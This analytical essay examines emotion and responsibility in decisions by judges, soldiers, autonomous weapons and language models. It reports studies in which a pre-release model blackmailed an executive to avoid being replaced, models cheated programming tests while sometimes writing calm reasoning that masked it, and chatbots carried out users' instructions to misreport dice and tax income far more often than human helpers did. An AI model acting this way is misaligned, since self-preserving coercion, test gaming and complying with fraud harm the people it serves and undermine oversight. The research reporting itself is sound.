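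An expert can outpredict a consistent rule only by knowing something the rule leaves out. Meehl's example was a professor who goes to the cinema on 90 percent of Fridays but has just broken his leg. Meehl accepted that a clinician might notice the broken leg, but argued that clinicians should still show, over many cases, that the exceptions they make are right more often than wrong. In most studies they haven't. This is a fair test of prediction, but a less obvious way to judge a sentencing hearing, where a defendant may have a claim to someone's attention whether or not it makes predictions more accurate on average.

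### Learning from decisions or from outcomes

Goldberg distinguishes formulas trained on past decisions, which estimate what the original decision-makers would have done, from formulas trained on outcomes, which estimate what will happen. Training on decisions averages out daily swings between severity and leniency, but it preserves any tendency that persists from day to day.

If the rule learns from ten years of the invented judge's sentences, including two years from the vengeful period, its bias is (2 × 8 + 8 × 2) / 10 = 3.2 months and its error is about 10, far better than the moody judge's 40. But every defendant from then on gets an extra 1.2 months because of a murder they had nothing to do with. The usual remedies for anger are also useless by this stage. Yip and Schweitzer could weaken anger's influence by prompting people to name its source, but such a prompt has no effect on a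 table of weights.

A model trained on good outcome data avoids copying human mistakes. The Blog of the APA's *The Use of Algorithms in Society* (2023) discusses a study by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues that compared an algorithm's bail decisions with those of judges in a simulation. The judges did badly with the riskiest defendants because they paid too much attention to the current offence. The strictest judges could have prevented as much crime while jailing 48.2 percent as many people. A model trained to imitate those judges would have copied their mistake. Field tests are needed to show whether such gains survive when real judges can ignore the algorithm.

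The outcomes a model is trained to predict can carry emotion too, because many of them record human decisions. Sunstein warns that discrimination may affect the outcome an algorithm is asked to predict. Rearrest is an example. If police officers make more arrests in one neighbourhood after somebody there kills a colleague, a model trained on arrests will rate the people who live there as riskier, and part of that higher rating will reflect the officers' anger. Even the "right answers" in Goldberg's study were other clinicians' diagnoses. Courts also never find out whether the defendants they jailed would have come back for trial, so outcome records are missing for the people judges treated most harshly.

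Some judgments can't be checked against an outcome, such as whether a burglar deserved a 14-month sentence. A machine that recommends punishments has to learn from people's past decisions or follow a scale that somebody wrote. Either way, it reproduces their views about what offenders deserve, along with some of the anger behind those views.

### One error in every case

A person who meets one official on a bad day may do better with the next. Suppose each of three letting agencies wrongly rejects one good tenant in ten. If the agencies judge independently, the chance that all three reject the same good tenant is one in a thousand. If all three use the same scoring software on the same data, that chance rises to one in ten, even though no agency has become less accurate.

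Researchers call this *algorithmic monoculture*. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisy, independent rules would. Buying from different suppliers may not help much, at least with language models, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found on three datasets that the more accurate models tend to make similar mistakes.

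The same problem limits the value of a second opinion. Averaging 29 psychologists' judgments helped in Goldberg's study because their errors differed. Averaging 29 copies of one model would not help, because they would all make the same errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a study of forecasters on the prediction website Metaculus, describes losing the benefit of averaging as the core worry about monoculture.

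On the other hand, an error that is the same in every case is easier to correct. Once someone knows that the vengeful rule adds 8 months, they can subtract 8 months from every sentence, and its error falls from 64 to zero. Subtracting 2 months from each of the moody judge's sentences only reduces his error from 40 to 36. So a consistent machine with a large bias can be a better starting point than an inconsistent person with a small one, provided somebody checks it against the right answer. If the people who own the rule were angry at the same defendants when they built it, they may not notice its bias.

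### Whether language models are calm

Burgess's points table is a fixed rule, so mood cannot affect its scores. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are a harder case because they learned to predict text that people wrote, some of it while furious or grieving. Their output also involves some randomness unless the operator switches it off, so the same file can get two different answers. For the argument about harm, whether they feel anything matters less than whether factors other than the evidence change their decisions.

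In one test, a user's emotional wording mostly had little effect on language models' accuracy. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, put a short emotional sentence from the user, such as an outburst of anger or fear, before questions that had a correct answer. On school mathematics problems, an angry sentence lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point for three of the four models and by 1.8 points for the fourth. Stronger wording made little further difference on medical questions. The biggest shifts came on questions about other people's intentions and feelings, where the same emotion helped some models and hurt others.

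This looks similar to the results on people, whose unrelated anger seemed to matter mainly when they had to guess at intentions. The similarity may be a coincidence, since Zhao's team measured accuracy, not severity. The team also found that rewording the mathematics problem itself cut accuracy by up to about eight points, which should worry an office more than an angry applicant. A decision that depends on how a clerk phrased the case is noisy, whatever anyone's mood.

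Models seem less calm when deciding whether to punish. In *Outraged AI*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025) gave four models and more than a thousand people a version of the money game. Participants could wipe out the earnings of a player who had split 30 points unfairly, but doing so cost them up to 9 of their own 10 points. The models punished more often than people did, and the cost of punishing deterred them less. People's punishment rose gradually as the split became more unequal, while the models' jumped as soon as the split went from 15–15 to 16–14.

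Liu's team then varied whether participants had to rate how pleasant and how intense their emotions were during the game. Asking for the ratings made both people and models more likely to punish. The increase was larger in three of the models than in people, and about the same in the fourth, OpenAI's o3-mini. The emotion here is integral, since it concerns the unfair split, and a rating does not prove feeling. But a designer who added "how does this make you feel?" to a form would make the system harsher, probably without meaning to.

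All four models are now old, and the two that reasoned at length before answering came closer to weighing the cost as people do. Newer models may do better still. Even so, the study shows that we can't assume a machine is dispassionate just because it is a machine.

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, and recorded the pattern of internal activity that went with each emotion. Their paper, *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, reports that the patterns also appeared outside the stories. When a user mentioned taking a painkiller, the "afraid" pattern grew stronger as the dose rose towards a lethal one.

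Sofroniew's team found no lasting mood in the model's activity. Its emotion patterns follow whatever the text is about at that point, though the model can look back at earlier text. It processed the same sentence about an anniversary party differently depending on whether the user had first described their marriage as going well or badly. It seems to follow that a model that starts afresh with each file would not carry a reaction to one defendant over to the next, while one that handles a hundred files in a single conversation might. The team did not test this on real decisions.

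The patterns also affect behaviour. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the same research, describes a test in which the model works as a company's email assistant. The emails show that the company is about to replace the model and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early, unreleased version of the model tried to blackmail the executive in 22 percent of runs. Artificially strengthening the "desperate" pattern raised that rate, and strengthening the "calm" pattern lowered it. The released version rarely does this.

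Goldenberg (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, doubts that these patterns are emotions. In people and animals, emotion reorganises attention, the speed of decisions and motivation, while the patterns in Claude only adjust the output. He may well be right, and the model may feel nothing. But that would not show that it judges coldly, because the patterns still change the output, and the output affects the defendant.

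### Even tone and sound judgement

Anthropic's researchers also gave the model programming tasks that it could pass only by cheating the tests. When they weakened the "calm" pattern, it cheated more, and its written reasoning was full of capital letters and outbursts. When they strengthened the "desperate" pattern, cheating rose by the same amount, but in some cases the reasoning still read as composed and methodical. A supervisor who relied on tone would have caught the cheating that came with outbursts but missed it in those cases. Anthropic warns that training a model not to express emotion may only teach it to hide these patterns.

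None of these experiments measured whether a composed answer makes people trust a machine more. The Israeli officer did trust a system more than a grieving soldier because it was cold. Many clinicians seem unmoved by the same quality. In *Clinicians' practices and attitudes toward depression assessment*, about one in ten said they used a statistical method to reach their final assessment, while 80 percent weighed the information by their own experience and judgement. Few validated, easy-to-use tools exist, so distrust may not be the reason.

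## Soldiers' emotions and the case for weapons without them

The Israeli officer who trusted a cold system over a grieving soldier was echoing an argument the American roboticist Ronald Arkin had made more than ten years earlier. Arkin goes further than the officer and wants robots that pick and attack targets themselves. He believes they could kill fewer civilians than soldiers do.

### Arkin's argument

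Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. Soldiers often break the laws of war, partly out of anger, fear, frustration and the wish for revenge.
2. Designers can build a robot that has none of these.
3. A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it isn't sure whom it is looking at.
4. Engineers can write the laws of war into the robot as limits on what it may do.
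5. So robots could break those laws less often than soldiers do, and fewer civilians would die.

Arkin adds that robots will have better sensors and will combine reports faster. They could also avoid "scenario fulfilment", the habit of fitting new information into what one already believes, which gets worse under stress. He says this habit probably played a part when the USS Vincennes, an American warship, shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

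Arkin doesn't expect robots to behave perfectly. He compares them with real soldiers, who often behave badly. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller (2023) similarly accuses critics of comparing autonomous weapons with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and never gets angry.

The point about self-protection may be the strongest, and it doesn't depend on emotion. Suppose a car approaches a checkpoint without slowing down, and the driver is either a bomber or someone with bad brakes. If the soldier on duty counts his own life and an innocent driver's life equally, and nobody else is in danger, shooting makes sense once the chance of a bomber, p, satisfies p > 1 − p, or p > 50 percent. If a robot is on duty instead, and losing it is a hundredth as bad as losing a life, shooting makes sense only if 0.01p > 1 − p, or p > 99 percent. The soldier's threshold would be lower even if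 he were perfectly calm, because he could be killed.

But a remote-controlled vehicle gives the same benefit and leaves the decision with a person. Arkin goes further because, he warns, distance allows "numbed killing". He mentions the operators in Nevada who bomb Afghanistan and Iraq. He therefore accepts much of the critics' objection that technology can make killing easier, and treats it as a reason to build restraint into the machine itself.

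### What troops in Iraq reported

Arkin's main evidence about soldiers' behaviour is a 2006 US Army survey, published that year as *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) IV Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07*. The team questioned 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines in Iraq, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health*. The army had run such surveys since 2003, but this was the first to cover battlefield ethics, according to the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*.

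About 10 percent of the troops said they had mistreated civilians, which meant unnecessarily hitting or kicking someone or damaging property. Only 47 percent of soldiers and 38 percent of Marines agreed that noncombatants deserved dignity and respect, and 17 percent of the troops thought all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. Fewer than half would have reported a comrade for unethical behaviour.

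Troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to report mistreating civilians as those with low levels. So were troops who had seen heavy combat or screened positive for a mental health problem. Troops who had lost a member of their team also reported more violations, which is the closest thing to direct evidence about the officer's grieving soldier.

A survey like this can show that abuse was fairly common and that angry troops admitted to more of it. The true rate could be higher than 10 percent, since people have good reasons not to admit abuse. The figure also counts a broken door the same as a beating and doesn't include killings.

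Nor can the survey show that anger caused the abuse. Troops in the worst places have more reason to be angry, and they also spend more time pointing guns at civilians. An older study of Vietnam veterans that Arkin cites shows how much exposure matters. All the men in heavy combat had seen atrocities, or had committed or helped in the murder of noncombatants. Among men in light combat it was 8 percent. (Having seen an atrocity is very different from having committed one, so this says little about how many men were guilty.)

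Even if anger caused the whole difference in Iraq, it would explain less of the abuse than "twice as likely" suggests. If calmer troops abuse civilians at rate r, and a fraction a of the troops are very angry and do so at rate 2r, the overall rate is (1 − a)r + 2ar = (1 + a)r. Calming everyone would lower it to r, a proportional fall of a/(1 + a). Abuse would fall by a quarter if a third of the troops were very angry, and by half if all of them were.

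The calmer troops presumably had some anger too, so this doesn't limit anger's total effect. Still, much of the abuse must have had other causes. Over a quarter of soldiers and a third of Marines did not agree that their officers and sergeants had made it clear that they must not mistreat civilians. About three in ten had faced ethical situations in which they didn't know what to do. Clearer orders and better training might help with both problems without replacing soldiers with machines.

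The survey's findings are mostly about how troops treat people under their control, while Arkin's robots would mainly decide whom to shoot. A robot would never kick a prisoner out of spite, but evidence that angry soldiers hit people does not show how often angry soldiers mistake a farmer for a fighter.

### Feelings that hold soldiers back

Emotions also stop soldiers from killing. Van Diggelen, Metcalfe and colleagues argue in *Role of emotions in responsible military AI* (2023) that everyone in the chain of decisions needs an appropriate level of emotional involvement. Arkin's own paper contains some support for this. He cites interviews with 400 American soldiers from the Second World War, of whom 80 percent had a chance to fire at the enemy in an engagement but only 15 percent did.

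Arkin uses this figure to show how hard it is to make people fight, but it can equally be read as reluctance to kill. Historians have since questioned the figure. Reluctance to shoot enemy soldiers isn't the same as care for civilians, who may be safer with a soldier who fires readily but only at legitimate targets.

Refusal matters more for the civilians. At My Lai in 1968, American soldiers killed hundreds of Vietnamese villagers. Some men in the company refused to shoot. The helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson landed between the troops and a group of villagers and got them flown to safety. In experiments on much less serious matters, human agents often refused dishonest instructions that machines carried out.

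The massacre still went ahead. In the Iraq survey, 45 percent of soldiers and 60 percent of Marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant, so conscience is an unreliable safeguard. Arkin's robot might be more reliable, since a limit in its software would block an order to kill noncombatants every time. But whoever controls the software can remove that limit from every robot at once, whereas an officer who wants a massacre has to persuade or frighten each soldier, and some will refuse.

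Evidence also comes from patients whose emotions no longer guide their choices, like those described earlier who knowingly kept picking the worse of two financial options. In 2007, Michael Koenigs and colleagues reported in Nature on six patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that links emotion to decisions. These patients were more willing than other people to approve of killing one person in an emotionally repellent way to save several. Their answers to other kinds of moral questions were normal.

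These patients had lost some of the resistance most people feel to killing one person to save more, but they hadn't become monsters, which is a point in Arkin's favour. Ethicists still disagree about whether that makes them worse judges. The laws of war require commanders to make a similar calculation, since they allow an attack that will kill civilians if the expected deaths aren't excessive compared with the military gain. A commander horrified by that calculation may call off a lawful strike and spare a family living next to the target.

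Arkin seems to see some use for this kind of feeling. He says he still has to develop techniques for adjusting a robot's limits after it breaks a norm, and that these would involve "affective processing", meaning something that functions like emotion. His own design may therefore need a substitute for guilt.

### Killing without anger

Anger and fear explain some atrocities, but governments have organised much of the worst killing calmly. Renic and Schwarz give several examples. In the Second Boer War, the British commander Herbert Kitchener ran sweeps of the countryside like a sporting shoot and measured success by the weekly "bag" of killed, captured and wounded. In the Nazi camps, guards sorted prisoners by coloured triangles sewn to their uniforms. In Vietnam, the US defense secretary Robert McNamara managed the war by numbers, above all the body count, which rewarded units for killing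 as many suspected enemies as possible.

Renic and Schwarz take their explanation from the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who asked why ordinary moral inhibitions fail. An authority approves the killing, so the people who carry it out stop treating it as their own choice. The work becomes routine, so there are fewer moments when someone might stop and object. Officials also describe the victims as less than human. All of this can happen without anyone losing their temper.

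Arkin's paper lists twelve reasons why armed groups kill civilians, taken from the writer Hugo Slim. Only revenge is plainly a matter of emotion. The others include punishing a population, removing people who might fight later, and killing because it helps win the war. Arkin replies that such thinking is foreign to artificial intelligence. That is true, but governments can think this way, and a robot with no motives of its own could still destroy a village if its orders defined everyone there as a target.

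The historical cases are limited as evidence. Renic and Schwarz say they don't consider autonomous weapons morally equal to genocide. Their examples are also extreme, and armies use calm, rule-bound systems every day to restrain violence, including the laws of war. Nor were the Nazi camps free of hatred. Still, the cases show that removing the killers' anger would not have saved most of the victims.

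Heller's complaint that critics idealise soldiers doesn't answer this. *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), a reply to him, argues that lawmakers wrote the laws of war with human abilities and weaknesses in mind. Critics can therefore doubt that machines fit those laws without idealising soldiers.

### A Ranger's mistake, and the limits of the law

Ray Ramos, a former US Army Ranger, has a better reason than most to want a machine's help. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading a platoon in the Khowst mountains of Afghanistan in August 2009. Twenty hours into a 27-hour firefight, radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement, his machine-gun team confirmed it, and he authorised them to fire. They fired at the wrong place and wounded two Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his sight. Ramos immediately told his commander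 that the decision and the responsibility were his.

Ramos thinks that software which compared the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have prevented the mistake, but he wants it to inform the person in charge, who would still decide. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to cause errors. But a child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and he argues that telling these apart takes judgement, which no amount of data or computing power will provide.

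His story supports that conclusion less well than he suggests. An experienced leader with good information made the wrong decision in the kind of fighting where he says human judgement is irreplaceable. Nothing in his account suggests that anger caused the mistake. Each report agreed with the last, which sounds more like Arkin's scenario fulfilment, possibly made worse by exhaustion. His claim about what AI can never do is also a forecast, and many similar forecasts have failed.

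The part of the story that a machine couldn't reproduce came afterwards, when someone said "that was me" and had to live with it. Schwarz centres her argument on this kind of answering for one's actions in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (Ethics & International Affairs, September 2026). She traces "responsibility" to the Latin for pledging something in return and argues that it is a relation between people, in which those who use force see those they harm as human beings.

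Schwarz also objects to judging military AI mainly by whether it complies with the law, because not everything lawful is ethical. This challenges the core of Arkin's case, which uses the law as its standard. A soldier may legally shoot an enemy who is washing in a river, but some soldiers would let him finish. Perfect compliance with the law would not require a robot to do the same. Arkin could fairly answer that civilians would gladly give up a few such mercies in exchange for fewer massacres. That might well be a good trade for them, if the robots really did obey the law.

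### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On July 6, 2026, a small Russian drone crashed into a wall near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men. Kramer (2026) reports in the New York Times article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that no human pilot was guiding it. Ukrainian officials and experts told him that people had programmed the drone to fly to that petrol station, and that it then chose its exact target, most likely propane tanks, by itself.

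The evidence that the drone was autonomous is good but incomplete. Investigators found no antennas on the drones, so no operator could have steered them by radio. They found small Nvidia computers inside, and said they could see stored images of the terrain and code showing which targets the drones had learned to recognise. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers were its own. But the account of the software comes from Ukrainian officials, whose country is at war with Russia, and the two wrecks they showed to reporters were from other drones. The wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article, as Meduza's *NYT* (2026) notes.

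The philosopher Robert Sparrow, who has called for a ban on autonomous weapons, doubts that the drone used in the Zaporizhzhia strike was "fully autonomous". In Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), he points out that people chose the petrol station, the kind of object to hit and the moment to launch. Older weapons could already do as much on their own. Israel's Harpy, for instance, flies around until an air defence radar switches on and then crashes into it. Sparrow finds the strike new mainly because civilians died and because the Russians used a cheap, widely available chip.

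The strike doesn't refute Arkin, because he proposed a robot with the laws of war built in, and this drone was trained to find propane tanks. But it does show that removing emotion achieves little by itself. The drone had no anger, fear or concern for its own survival, and that did not make it turn away from a student running for shelter. It also had no antenna, so nobody could have called it off.

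A person probably made the worst decision. Local air defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been aiming these drones at pumps and tanks in petrol stations, although nobody knows why. Moffett (2026) argues in *Faster, not wiser* that the civilians were not the target but that treating all fuel canisters as targets is probably a war crime. The drone would have flown to the petrol station whether the person who chose it was furious or calm.

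It is also unclear whether a pilot would have done better. A pilot watching through a camera might have seen Bubynets and steered away, or might have hit the tanks as ordered and killed more people. Thousands of Ukrainian civilians have died in Russian airstrikes, so human involvement does not guarantee that civilians will be spared.

An earlier case is even further from Arkin's plan. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports a Ukrainian manufacturer's claim that ten autonomous quadcopters killed two Russian soldiers in a test near Bakhmut. The quadcopters were instructed to destroy everything they encountered. A weapon with those instructions complies with the law only if no civilian is present.

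### What would test the argument

Arkin's premise about emotion is probably at least partly true, but it gives his case little support. A landmine has no anger and doesn't protect itself, yet it kills farmers years after a war ends. His case depends much more on two other premises, that a robot can tell civilians from fighters and that its owners will build in the legal limits and leave them there. Arkin calls the first a daunting problem that remains to be solved. He says much less about the second, although his own list of reasons for killing civilians shows why it matters.

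Researchers could test directly whether machines would make fewer mistaken attacks than soldiers. CNA (2018), an American defence research organisation, recommends judging lethal autonomy by its outcomes, especially whether it reduces mistaken attacks. A fair trial would give the same realistic scenes to rested soldiers, to exhausted and angry ones, to soldiers with software that flags contradictions, and to a machine acting alone. It would have to count both the civilians each group shot and the attackers it missed, because a machine that never fired would shoot no civilians.

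If the angry soldiers shot many more civilians than the rested ones, and the machine matched the rested ones, that would support Arkin's view of emotion. If soldiers with warning software did as well as the machine alone, there would be little reason to remove the soldiers, and Ramos would be right for practical reasons. The comparison also depends on what the robot replaces. Some experts told Kramer that AI weapons could be safer than unguided bombs and shells, which can't detect what they are about to hit. Improving on those weapons is easier than matching the conduct of a careful soldier.

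The second premise is harder to test, because a trial run by careful researchers cannot show how an army will use the weapon years into a war. The evidence would have to come from armies' own records of what limits they set, when they loosened them, and how many more attacks they made once attacking no longer put their own people at risk.

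## Whether people feel less responsible when a machine takes part

Critics argue that armies might attack more often with machines, both because their own soldiers face less risk and because people who act through a machine feel less responsible. The second reason applies to banks as much as to armies, and psychologists and economists have tested it with dice, small sums of money, simulated drones and moral dilemmas. Their results are easy to misread because feeling less responsible, behaving worse and causing more harm don't always go together. A nurse who follows a dosing program may feel less responsible for each dose and still give patients safer ones. A clerk who trusts a faulty fraud detector may feel fully responsible, try to be fair, and still cut off innocent people.

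People already feel less responsible when they share a decision with other people, so a machine might weaken someone's sense of responsibility no more than a colleague would. The effect may also depend on the machine's role. Köbis, Bonnefon and Rahwan, in *Bad machines corrupt good morals*, distinguish machines that carry out instructions from those that share a decision or give advice. Participants in these experiments risked no lawsuit or scandal, so the results are about conscience, not about the protection from blame a judge might gain by following a recommendation.

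### Cheating without spelling it out

Most people want to see themselves as honest, and that stops many of them from cheating even when nobody would catch them. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) propose in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* that a machine weakens this restraint when people can get the dishonest result without explicitly asking for it. A landlord who tells a pricing program to fix rents with her competitors has to face what she is doing, but if she tells it to maximise income, she may end up with the same rents and a clear conscience.

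In a test of the idea, each participant watched ten die rolls on a screen and reported them, earning one cent for every point reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so honest reporting earned 35 cents and reporting ten sixes earned 60.

The first study had 597 American participants. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others had a simple program report for them. Depending on their group, they instructed it in one of three ways:

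- They wrote a rule for each number, such as "if the die shows 1, report 6".
- They chose the example reports it would learn from, which were honest, sometimes inflated or always six.
- They set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

| Who reported the rolls | Participants who stayed honest |
|---|---|
| The participant | about 95% |
| A program following the participant's rules | about 75% |
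| A program trained on examples the participant chose | about 50% |
| A program with a goal the participant set | about 15% |

A second study, with 801 people, gave almost the same figures for those who chose to use the program.

The 15 percent figure makes people look more dishonest than they were. Only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest, so random clicking would have looked honest 14 percent of the time, and moving the dial one notch counted as partial cheating. But random clicking would also have put only 14 percent of people at the profit end, and at least a quarter chose it. The pattern also held when the researchers compared the totals that people's instructions produced.

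The result for written rules doesn't fit the theory, and Köbis and colleagues had not expected it. These participants had to spell out their cheating, so it should have felt as bad as lying themselves, yet honesty still fell from 95 to 75 percent. One possible reason is that people who write a rule lie only once, in advance, while people who report for themselves must repeatedly misstate a number they have just seen.

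In the second study, participants could also choose to report the rolls themselves. The researchers expected more people to use the program when they could instruct it vaguely, but about half used it whichever way they had to instruct it. People took advantage of vague instructions when they could give them, but they don't seem to have chosen the program for that reason.

Both studies measured behaviour. The researchers also asked participants how guilty and responsible they felt, but could not clearly interpret the answers. The idea that vague instructions eased people's consciences is therefore an inference from how much they cheated.

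### Asking people and asking machines to cheat

The dice studies compared using a machine with acting alone, so they could not show whether people would ask a human helper to cheat just as readily. The researchers then had 390 people do the dice task themselves and also write instructions in ordinary language, one set for a chatbot and one for a person. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, roughly the same share as with written rules. People did not ask the chatbot to cheat significantly more often than they asked the person.

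The theory does not easily explain this, because ordinary language lets people be as vague as they like. Anyone could have written "do whatever is best for me", but people cheated far less than they did with the dial. The dial may have encouraged cheating by presenting profit as one of the official settings.

In a tax version, 695 people earned money by sorting odd and even numbers and then declared their income, 35 percent of which went to the Red Cross. On average, they intended the chatbot to declare 82.9 percent of what they had earned and the human helper to declare 85.0 percent. The gap is small but statistically significant, and two percentage points would matter to a real tax authority.

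The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* quotes Zoe Rahwan, one of the lead researchers, as saying that AI can induce people to request things they would not "potentially request from other humans". The instructions give this claim only weak support. A further experiment, in which people could pick a helper based on its past reports, gives slightly more. People preferred dishonest helpers, both human and machine, but were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person.

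The bigger difference was in how often people and machines followed instructions to cheat. The researchers recruited 975 people to act as helpers in the dice task and offered them up to 50 cents for doing what the writer wanted. When the writer wanted them to cheat as much as possible, 42 percent of the human helpers did so, compared with 93 percent for the language model GPT-4. In the tax task, the figures were 26 percent for people and 61 percent for the model. Many of the human helpers reported honestly instead, even though it cost them money.

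Suppose 100 people want a helper to cheat as much as possible on the dice. With human helpers, 42 of them succeed, and with the model, 93 do. The harm more than doubles, although nobody has become less honest or feels less responsible. The human helpers who refused acted, on a tiny scale, like the soldiers who refused to shoot at My Lai, and replacing them with the model removes most of that check.

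The researchers then tried adding warnings. Without a warning, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet cheated on the dice as instructed 98 percent of the time, and Llama 3.3 did so 79 percent of the time. The first warning was a general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness, the second was a statement that misreporting dice is dishonest, and the third was an explicit ban on misreporting. The researchers put each warning either in the operator's background instructions to the model or at the end of the user's message.

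GPT-4, the oldest of the four, mostly stopped cheating after any of the warnings. The other three mostly kept cheating unless the flat prohibition came at the end of the user's message. This safeguard is impractical because people who want to cheat won't add the prohibition themselves, and an operator would have to write a new one for every task. All four models date from 2023 or 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to how current models behave.

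A more durable remedy may be to change how people give instructions. In *Tempted to cheat?*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, Köbis says interfaces should make it harder to "hide behind the machine". Going by the dice studies, replacing the dial with written rules would raise honesty from 15 to 75 percent. Letting people do the task themselves would raise it further. In the two later studies, 74 percent of participants said they would prefer to do the task themselves in future.

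### Sharing a decision with a computer

In *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine*, Kirchkamp and Strobel (2018) compared people deciding alone, with another person and with a computer. The 399 participants, mostly students in the German city of Jena, played a game in which a person deciding alone could keep €12 and leave another player €2, or give each of them €10. When two people decided together, the unequal split went ahead only if both chose it. In the third version, a computer made the second choice, and it chose the unequal split as often as people had in earlier sessions.

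Deciders rated how responsible they felt for the outcome, from 0 to 100. Those who decided alone felt about 14 points more responsible than those who decided with another person. Those paired with a computer felt about 2 points less responsible than those paired with a person, a difference that could easily be chance. They were roughly 16 points below those who decided alone, although the researchers did not test that difference directly. Sharing the decision seems to have made people feel less responsible, whether their partner was a person or a computer.

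Feeling less responsible did not clearly make people act more selfishly. People deciding alone made selfish choices least often, those deciding with a computer more often, and those deciding with another person most often, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Guilt also hardly differed between the groups. With only about 60 deciders in each group, the study could have missed a moderate effect. In a much smaller experiment that Kirchkamp and Strobel cite, 26 percent chose selfishly when deciding alone, compared with 65 percent when two people had to agree.

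Kirchkamp and Strobel expected people to feel more responsible when working with a computer than with a person, because a computer cannot take the blame. Their study did not find this, but *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* did. In its first study, 302 people imagined working in a two-member team that handled bank loans, and learned that an audit had held the team responsible for discriminating against applicants. Participants rated their own responsibility at 48 out of 100 if their teammate was an AI, and 41 if it was a colleague. In a later study, in which the team had lent people more than they could repay, the figures were 59 and 48.

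The proposed explanation is that people see an AI as bound by its instructions and so assume the human had more freedom to act differently. Answers to separate questions about who had more autonomy partly supported this.

The two results may differ because participants answered different questions. Kirchkamp and Strobel asked people how responsible they felt. In the bank studies, people divided responsibility between themselves and a partner, so anyone who thought software can't be responsible had to assign all of it to themselves, even if they felt no guiltier. The bank cases were also imaginary, and the researchers did not register their plans in advance.

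None of the bank participants worked alone, so the studies can't show whether working with an AI makes people feel less responsible than working alone does. The studies also measured feelings of responsibility only after the harm was done, too late for those feelings to prevent it.

*Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI* links responsibility more closely to behaviour. Participants decided how much of $10 to give to another person and could involve ChatGPT in the decision. The roughly 35 percent who did gave significantly less. People with a generous disposition, who presumably feel more uncomfortable keeping the money, were more likely to involve ChatGPT, as were people who held the AI more responsible. These results fit the theory well but don't establish cause and effect, because some people may have decided to keep the money first, then involved ChatGPT and called it responsible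 afterwards.

Delegation can also make people behave better. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports this for a game in which a group must contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. One possible reason is that people who settle their contributions in advance can't cut them out of irritation at someone who gives too little. If so, the result supports the case for unfeeling machines. The paper also cites older work by Hamman and colleagues in which people who had to choose a delegate tended to pick the one who would give away the least, so people were already using go-betweens to be selfish before AI.

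### Having only one option

*Don't blame me* tested what happens when a machine narrows a person's choices. Its 274 participants supervised a self-flying delivery drone on ten flights. Something went wrong on each flight, such as bad weather or a broken camera. The screen then showed six possible actions, and participants had seven seconds to pick one or reject them all. A simulated AI greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving some participants with all six and others with four, two or one.

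The right action was available on every flight except the last, when the drone crashed whatever participants did. Participants then rated how far they agreed that they had been responsible for the crash. Those with only one available action felt less responsible than everyone else. They also felt that they had done less to cause the crash and had known less about what was happening. The groups with two, four and six actions did not differ significantly. The paper's abstract and results are inconsistent about whether the one-action group also blamed the system differently.

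The one-action group had good reason to feel less responsible. They could only accept or refuse, and refusing would not have saved the drone. They refused in 22 of about 700 decisions. Their position was close to that of a person carrying out an order with no good alternative, so feeling less responsible was not necessarily a failure of conscience.

It did not lead to worse results either. Over the first nine flights, the one-action group made the best decisions and made them fastest, but this was almost certain because the only action they could choose was the right one. That left them little to be careful about, so the experiment can't show whether people who feel less responsible take less care. Nobody stood to gain from a crash either, so it also didn't test whether a sense of responsibility helps people resist temptation.

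Supervisors felt about as responsible with two options as with six. This could reassure designers that they can remove many bad options without making supervisors feel like bystanders. It could also tempt them to add a useless second option so that the supervisor feels responsible and can take the blame. The researchers call such options "pseudo-choices" and argue that this kind of supervision should not satisfy legal requirements for human oversight.

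How responsible people feel may depend partly on how much control they feel they have, which psychologists call the *sense of agency*. Researchers can ask people about it directly or use an indirect measure, described in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, based on how much time people perceive between an action and its effect. The gap seems shorter when people act deliberately than when their body moves involuntarily, so a shorter perceived gap suggests a stronger sense of agency.

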